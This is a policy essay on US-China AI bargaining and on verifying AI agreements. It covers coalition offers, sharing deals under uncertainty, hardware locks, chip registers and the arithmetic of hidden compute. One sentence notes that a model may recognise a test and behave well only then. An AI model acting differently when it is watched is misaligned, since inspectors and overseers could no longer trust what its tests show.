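Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out terms for the coalition. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would defend one another and help drugs designed with AI reach patients sooner. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but members would have to reject AI-powered repression, a condition China could hardly meet without changing how it governs.

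*The Free World Must Prevail*, in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, starts from the premise that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Aschenbrenner proposes that a close alliance of democracies develop it and offer a wider group of countries, including non-democracies, its peaceful benefits and a promise not to use it to attack them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects. Beijing would have to concede less than under Amodei's version, because it would not have to govern differently. But if Aschenbrenner is right about the advantage, nothing would force the alliance to keep its promise.

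American policy has given even friendly countries reason to doubt such offers. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups and placed almost no limits on chip sales to close allies. By May 2025, a week before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The order that cut off foreign users from Anthropic's best models came one day after Amodei's June essay (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026).

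Countries still want what the United States offers. Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Neither competes for the lead in AI, so both can accept dependence on American technology more easily than China can.

### An offer addressed to Beijing

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls can only delay China from getting very powerful AI, because it has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. Each tenfold increase in compute also brings much less than a tenfold improvement, so the United States cannot count on spending its way to a permanent monopoly.

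They recommend that Washington reassure Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. A party that feared for its survival might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or build enormous data centres faster than the United States could. This reassurance removes the most threatening part of Amodei's offer. But it is only a promise, and American politicians who want the party to fall could still say so publicly.

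Brundage and Werner also suggest that the American government pay to repair flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use. China would benefit at once and could inspect the repairs. The repairs could show goodwill, but Washington could not make them conditional on Chinese restraint because it could not withhold them from China alone.

Anthropic takes the opposite view of timing, arguing that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it first defends its advantage in compute. Aschenbrenner earlier made a similar case for a healthy lead. Both arguments face the objection that China might respond while the lead is growing.

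### Deals made before anyone has won

Two rivals could also agree to share while neither knows who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that a sure 20% of future power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of it. The argument depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a country cares more about its first tenth of the world's resources than about its last. For example, if the value of a share is its square root, a sure 20% is worth √0.20, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.20 × 1 = 0.20.

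On these assumptions, the weaker state would accept any sure share above 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.20. The favourite's 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80, the same as a sure 64%, so it would accept any sure share above that. Together, the two states need only 68% of the total to be as well off as without a deal, which leaves 32% to bargain over. The table shows how that surplus shrinks as the winner becomes easier to predict.

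| Chance that the United States wins | Least it would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | None |

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion while assuming that returns diminish faster. In its example, the winner of an even contest would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each side would value that gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units, but an equal split would give each 5,000. Even with uneven odds, both would prefer the equal split as long as each had at least about an 8% chance of winning.

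A short lead helps because it keeps the outcome uncertain, but the two governments also have to agree roughly on the odds. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, while Beijing thinks the chances are even. If each government values a share of the total at its square root, Washington will accept no less than 81% and Beijing no less than 25%. Those shares add up to 106%, so no deal is possible. Trump's confidence that the United States is winning is therefore an obstacle, even if he wants to avoid a gamble.

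A sharing deal could also make a pause easier to accept, because it would narrow the gap between winning and losing. In the game-theoretic model of a moratorium, both states were more willing to stop when the winner's advantage was smaller. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that cooperation might make the total benefits much larger, so a modest share of a safe and prosperous world could be worth more than most of what was left after a fight.

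### What could bind the winner

Suppose the United States promises China 20% of the world's resources and then wins. The uncertainty that made the deal attractive is gone, and the United States would now gain by breaking its promise. Keeping it would leave the United States with 80%, worth 0.89 on the square-root scale, while breaking it would leave the United States with everything, worth 1. A court can make a reluctant insurer pay after a house burns down, but no court could make a country with a decisive military advantage hand over a fifth of the world's resources.

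Forethought considers several ways around this problem. In one, the two powers would agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever gained a decisive advantage, and each could retaliate if the other grew too fast. This would work only if both could see what the other was doing, no single breach could settle the contest, and both cared enough about the future. As with sharing knowledge step by step, the laggard could still compete if the leader cheated. The main weakness is that one side might develop a decisive technology in secret.

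Each country could instead build AI systems that would retaliate automatically against a breach, even if its leaders preferred to back down. It could also install a system that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. Either system would have to be reliable and impossible to switch off secretly, and the rival would have to be able to verify this. AI developers in 2026 could not guarantee that their models would always refuse a forbidden request, so governments would be rash to let such systems decide when to retaliate.

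The two powers could jointly build a force stronger than either of them, which would enforce the deal as a third party. In the past, whoever captured such a force would have ruled the world. Forethought suggests that AI systems designed by both sides might be harder to capture. Less drastically, the two countries could merge some of their activities, perhaps including AI development, so that neither could easily do without the other. European states did this with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, but they were allies under American protection, and the process took decades.

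Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some combination of methods could work, though it accepts that leaders may find them too strange to trust. *Sharing the AI Windfall* is more cautious about the last stage of a race. It lists familiar ways to make promises credible, such as ratified treaties, small reversible steps and valuables held in escrow, but warns that these may stop working once other states believe, rightly or wrongly, that the leader could soon break any agreement with few consequences.

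The governments could agree only on how either may use a very capable system, without dividing up the future. They might require safety tests and approve a list of purposes before deployment. They could easily approve medical research and rule out promoting one country's ideology. Physics research would be harder to decide on, because it could lead to both new sources of energy and new weapons. The winner would give up less than a fifth of everything, so it would be less tempted to break the agreement. But the loser would still need to be able to see what the system was doing and respond if the winner moved on to forbidden uses.

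### The danger of agreeing too early

A deal that depends on ignorance must be made before the two sides understand what they are trading. Forethought worries that people might sign away resources whose value they cannot yet judge. It cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave all citizens privatisation vouchers. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. A government could make a similar mistake, and later generations would bear the consequences.

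One safeguard is a time limit. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. A Chinese-American deal could cover only the resources that either country was likely to use within 20 years. But the stronger country would dictate the next terms, so both might race to be stronger when the first deal expired.

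Forethought also suggests capping how much anyone can commit, or cancelling a deal that a trusted future AI model judges to have been foolish from the start. A cap limits the damage from a bad deal but also reduces the insurance that made the deal worth having. A right to cancel is more dangerous between states, because the winner would have a strong incentive to claim that it had been foolish to promise so much.

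Despite these doubts, Forethought is most enthusiastic about early deals between great powers, because they would leave the world with more than one centre of power. It seems right about that benefit, but it also thinks these deals are the least likely to happen. The difficulty of holding the winner to a deal is a good reason to agree.

### When sharing arms the recipient

Even a leader that wants to keep its promise has to consider how the recipient will use the technology it shares. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, model a leader that can give a laggard access to technology useful for making both civilian goods and weapons. After the transfer, each country divides its resources between goods and weapons. If peace holds, each consumes the goods it made. If conflict breaks out, all the goods are pooled and each country takes a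 share in proportion to its weapons.

The transfer makes the laggard more productive, which enlarges the pool, but it also leads both countries to arm more. The laggard always gains overall, but the leader may lose, especially if conflict is likely and the laggard starts far behind.

The arithmetic is simplest when conflict is certain. Suppose the leader has resources worth 100, and the transfer raises the laggard's resources by the amount shown.

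| Laggard's resources | Leader's payoff without the transfer | Leader's payoff with it | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 100 | 53.7 | 50 | Refuse |
| From 20 to 100 | 42.0 | 50 | Share |
| From 20 to 40 | 42.0 | 35 | Refuse |

A laggard with only 10 or 20 puts everything into weapons, so a small improvement mostly adds weapons, and the leader has to arm more in response. The larger pool compensates the leader only once the laggard is productive enough to make plenty of civilian goods as well. The leader therefore refuses to share in the last case, where the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. Camacho and colleagues call the result a "low-technology trap", because leaders are least willing to help the countries furthest behind.

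Between 1995 and 2018, inventors in technologically leading countries took out fewer patents in lagging countries when the two were in conflict, as measured by sanctions, especially if the technological gap was wide. This fits the model, though patents are an imperfect measure of technology transfer, and a company may avoid a sanctioned market for commercial reasons.

The model offers little support for sharing chips, where the gap between the United States and China is wide, and more for sharing AI models, where it is narrow. But the laggard in the model promises nothing in return for the technology, and such a promise is central to the bargains in this section. A Chinese limit on military AI could make worthwhile a transfer that the United States would otherwise refuse. Washington would then need to verify the limit, since the same chips can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory.

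### China as a competing supplier

Other countries can share AI too. Chinese companies publish the weights of capable models for anyone to download, while the best American models are mostly available only through their developers' services. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may reasonably prefer a model several months behind the best if nobody can switch it off. O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that his coalition might have to compete with Chinese offers with fewer conditions.

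In July 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which its premier, Li Qiang, had proposed in Shanghai a year earlier. China had presented the idea as a way to help developing countries share in AI's benefits. The organisation also gives countries an alternative if they dislike the conditions of an American coalition.

Competition between Washington and Beijing to supply AI to other countries benefits those countries, which can ask both sides for more. But it also makes sharing less effective as a reward for restraint, as happened with nuclear exports during the Cold War, because a supplier that punishes a customer may lose it to a rival. Washington and Beijing could avoid this problem by agreeing on minimum safety conditions for the countries they supply. Such an agreement would not require either to slow its own programme.

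American officials have tried to compete without giving up their lead. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended making useful AI applications widely available so that fewer countries would want frontier computing power of their own. It also supported building data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute.

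None of this gives China much reason to stop its own programme. It has good models, customers for them and an organisation of its own, so a place in an American-led coalition would add little. It cannot yet make enough advanced chips, and it has no say over what American laboratories build next. Enough chips and a say in that work are what it would find hardest to get elsewhere, and both are forms of power.

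## Checking that both sides keep an AI agreement

If China slowed its AI programme in exchange for American chips or a say over American laboratories, the United States would want to know whether China had stopped the forbidden work. China would want to know whether American companies were also holding back and whether it was receiving everything the United States had promised.

Money and chips are easy to check on delivery. If the United States promised access to a particular AI model, China could ask for cryptographic proof that the answers it received came from that model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses this method. If the United States promised its best model, China would still need to see inside the American laboratories to confirm that it was the best.

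Checking that China had stopped would be harder, but the United States would start with good satellites, spies, and the sales records of the firms that make most of the world's advanced chips. China also has only about a seventh of America's computing power, so there is less to account for.

### Why the leader is hardest to check

China could not judge American restraint by testing American products. Baker and colleagues point out that testing public products reveals nothing about models a company uses only internally, for example in unsafe research. A dishonest developer might also recognise a test and make the product behave well. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, Chinese observers would have seen only the weaker models on sale. A laboratory can train, test and use a model indoors, where rivals cannot see it, whereas in 1970 each superpower could watch the other's missile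 tests.

The size of the American industry makes this worse, because every method of checking leaves a margin of error. Suppose inspectors could account for 95% of each country's computing power. The 5% they missed in the United States would equal about a third of China's total. A margin that satisfied Washington could leave Beijing seriously worried.

Limits on research are even harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Nobody could reliably find every group of chips that small. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a laboratory would need many more chips before it could rely on them. But a leader could collect promising ideas during a pause and test them all in large experiments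 once the deal ended.

Scher lists 28 ways to check on research. They include resident auditors, which American nuclear power stations have had since 1978, and AI systems that search a company's code for forbidden experiments. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor. Monitoring them will help less as AI systems take over the research, because AI systems are much easier to copy and hide than scientists.

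### The methods and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle check a whole agreement by itself, but they recommend using several because a cheat will look for the weakest part of the system.

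*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates how long each verification method would take to design and install. The estimates assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates.

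| Method | Readiness | Time to build | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and satellite images | High | Under a year | Small or disguised sites |
| Register of chips | High | Under a year | Chips sold before it began |
| Inspectors in data centres | High | Under a year | Exposes sites and secrets |
| Limits on connections between chips | High | Under a year | New training methods may get round them |
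| Sensors for power and network traffic | High | 1 to 3 years | Imprecise |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Needs computers both sides trust |
| Chips that report their location | High | 2 to 4 years | Owners may fake the signal |
| Locked devices attached to chips | Medium | 2 to 5 years | Tampering and hidden flaws |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | High | Under a year | Staff may be loyal or afraid |

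"High" means only that engineers know of no major technical obstacle, so a method can be highly feasible and still take four years.

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites work well for sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. An automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling units like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Satellite images also do not show what a data centre's chips are doing.

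A register would record who owns each chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track. Of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

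Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and put cameras on the doors to confirm that the chips have not moved. They could read the code to learn what the chips are doing, but developers regard their code as one of their most valuable secrets.

Monitoring networks would reveal less to inspectors. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, but chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. This would make large training runs impractical, and inspectors could enforce it with existing equipment and without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the best options if governments need an agreement soon. But a leader could still use a secret model it had already trained, and could still run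 AI systems that do research inside a laboratory.

Re-running parts of the training is a more thorough check. A developer keeps a complete record of a training run, including the data, the settings and saved versions of the model. Inspectors choose short stretches at random and repeat them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the work probably happened as the developer described. The inspectors then add up the declared work and compare it with everything the chips could have done. If the declared work accounts for almost all of that capacity, the chips could not also have done a large secret run.

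The sum is hard to do because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so they might perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a run that needed only 10²⁵. A developer could claim that the extra operations were repeats when they had been used to train a secret model. Power sensors would provide a rough check. Network taps could provide a second by copying a random sample of the data passing between chips, though the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips.

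Interviews and whistleblowers need no new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who could be interviewed or report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers and their families asylum, along with rewards like those of the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. A government could try to prevent leaks by using a small, carefully watched team, and automation will make such teams more practical.

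### How much could stay hidden

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* discusses a proposal for a verified deal between America and China. The proposal's designers expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out a secret site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips if a government tries hard to conceal it, though the larger site would be difficult to hide.

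The table shows how long a secret training run would take at these sizes. It assumes every chip is an H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The limit of 10²⁴ operations comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
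| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 300,000 | 2½ hours | 3 months |

A single hidden site could therefore break the stricter limit in days. That alone would gain the cheating side little, because the limit is far below what GPT-4 needed. A run of 10²⁷ operations would be about 50 times the size of GPT-4's and would take 100,000 hidden chips most of a year. If researchers found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the operations, the run would take 29 days.

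A hidden site of that size would need a lot of power and people. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour, and many repairs require a technician on site. Partly for this reason, Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres an unlikely hiding place. Underground sites and disguised factories are more plausible, but they also need technicians, any of whom might reveal the site.

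A government could instead spread the chips over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that inspectors using several methods together would very probably discover such a project. *additional research for plan a* is less confident about secret projects in general, reporting that members of the Plan A team had different intuitions and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

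These figures are more reassuring to the United States than to China. They cover chips that inspectors never find, while China would worry mainly that known American data centres were doing something other than what their owners had declared.

### When inspection helps an attacker

Baker and colleagues draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why states so seldom agree to limit arms when arms races cost them so much. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough inspection to show that each side is complying, but that the same inspection may teach a rival how to attack. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, the states go on arming, even if both would have kept the agreement. The Soviet Union's objection to Baruch's proposed survey of its uranium fits this explanation well.

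An AI data centre's location is useful to a rival planning sabotage or an air strike, and its contents, above all the model weights, are useful to a thief. China probably has more to fear from revealing locations, because it has fewer data centres and some hold smuggled chips. The United States has more to fear from revealing contents, because a stolen model could quickly end its lead.

The danger from revealing locations may be tolerable. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But those countries could have retaliated after losing many bases, whereas a few strikes might cripple an AI programme. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed international ownership to avoid intrusive inspection, but neither the United States nor China is likely to accept that for its data centres.

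Inspectors could work in a jointly guarded computer centre to keep the inspected country's data secret. The inspecting country would supply the machines so that it could trust the results. The inspected country would control everything that left the building, so that little more than "pass" or "fail" got out. Engineers could also use confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets an agreed program examine secret data without showing it to anyone.

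Today's chips are probably not secure enough to verify an AI agreement. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and governments have far greater resources. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Delaying inspections would partly solve the problem, because secrets lose value quickly when a lead is short. American companies could deposit encrypted records of their work now and let Chinese inspectors open them eight months later, when Chinese laboratories would probably have caught up with most of that work. China would learn of any cheating late, perhaps too late if it had given the United States a decisive advantage. But American companies would accept a fuller inspection after a delay than they would immediately.

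### Locks that enforce the deal

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would use hardware to enforce an agreement. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case. It would monitor the chip and could block forbidden work, and the case would disable the chip if anyone forced it open. In one version, each chip would need a licence that expires, and inspectors would renew it only while the owner complied.

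Under an ordinary treaty, a government that leaves can use all its chips immediately. If nearly every chip had a lock, that government could use only the chips it had hidden or managed to unlock. It could not get far ahead before others responded, so it would gain less by leaving. This would make the larger American stock of chips less of a threat to China if the draft treaty collapsed. The locks would also stay in place after an election, even if a new president dropped the previous one's promises.

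In *Part III* of a series commissioned by ARIA, a British research agency, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use game theory to conclude that agreements of this kind could be stable under reasonable assumptions. However, their model is simple and treats actions and outcomes as binary.

The argument also depends on the locks being hard to break. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a factory had secretly included 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 10,000, enough for a serious training run, inspectors would almost certainly find at least one. But someone stealing a model from the system might need only one compromised device, which inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of catching.

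Each government would also suspect the other of building a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie propose that the two sides design it together, or that each supply its own security processor and the device lock itself if the two processors give different results. They say the sealed case would be the hardest part to trust, because engineers have no established way to prove that a physical barrier works.

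China would also worry that a hostile government that controlled the licences could switch off much of China's AI industry, because a lock that can stop a forbidden training run can also stop a permitted one. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which inspectors see every licence but cannot refuse one. That would protect China but remove the enforcement. Even with perfect locks, the United States could order new chips without them, so China would still need inspectors at the factories.

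### Building time and the length of the lead

The American lead in models is about four to eight months. In that time the two governments could set up little more than a register, inspections, limits on connections between chips, and interviews. Locked devices would take two to five years, so if work began in January 2027 they would be ready between 2029 and 2032. Only the American lead in chips might last that long. The United States also could not pause and wait for the devices, because Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

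Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology. An early agreement is therefore possible, but it would need the most intrusive inspections, which Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests governments would resist most. This is a good reason to build the verification devices before anyone has agreed on limits. Neither government can be sure which of them will be ahead when the devices are ready, so both have some reason to want a fair design.

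Verification hardware would be a small expense for the industry. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about Plan A, estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Research spending has been far lower. Funders granted $4.1 million for work on FlexHEGs in 2024 and announced another $2 million to $10 million for related devices in 2025.

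Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. They used confidential computing to carry out safety tests without exposing secrets. The pilot involved a willing company and a friendly government, so it did not test whether the method would withstand a state trying to cheat.

The 2026 studies of hidden chips, underwater sites and research limits describe the gaps more precisely but do not fill them. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could take up some of this work. Baker and colleagues recommend inviting skilled attackers, perhaps through an international competition, to break prototype devices before anyone relies on them. American and Chinese engineers could begin by attacking the same prototype, without either country having to reveal a model or the location of a data centre.
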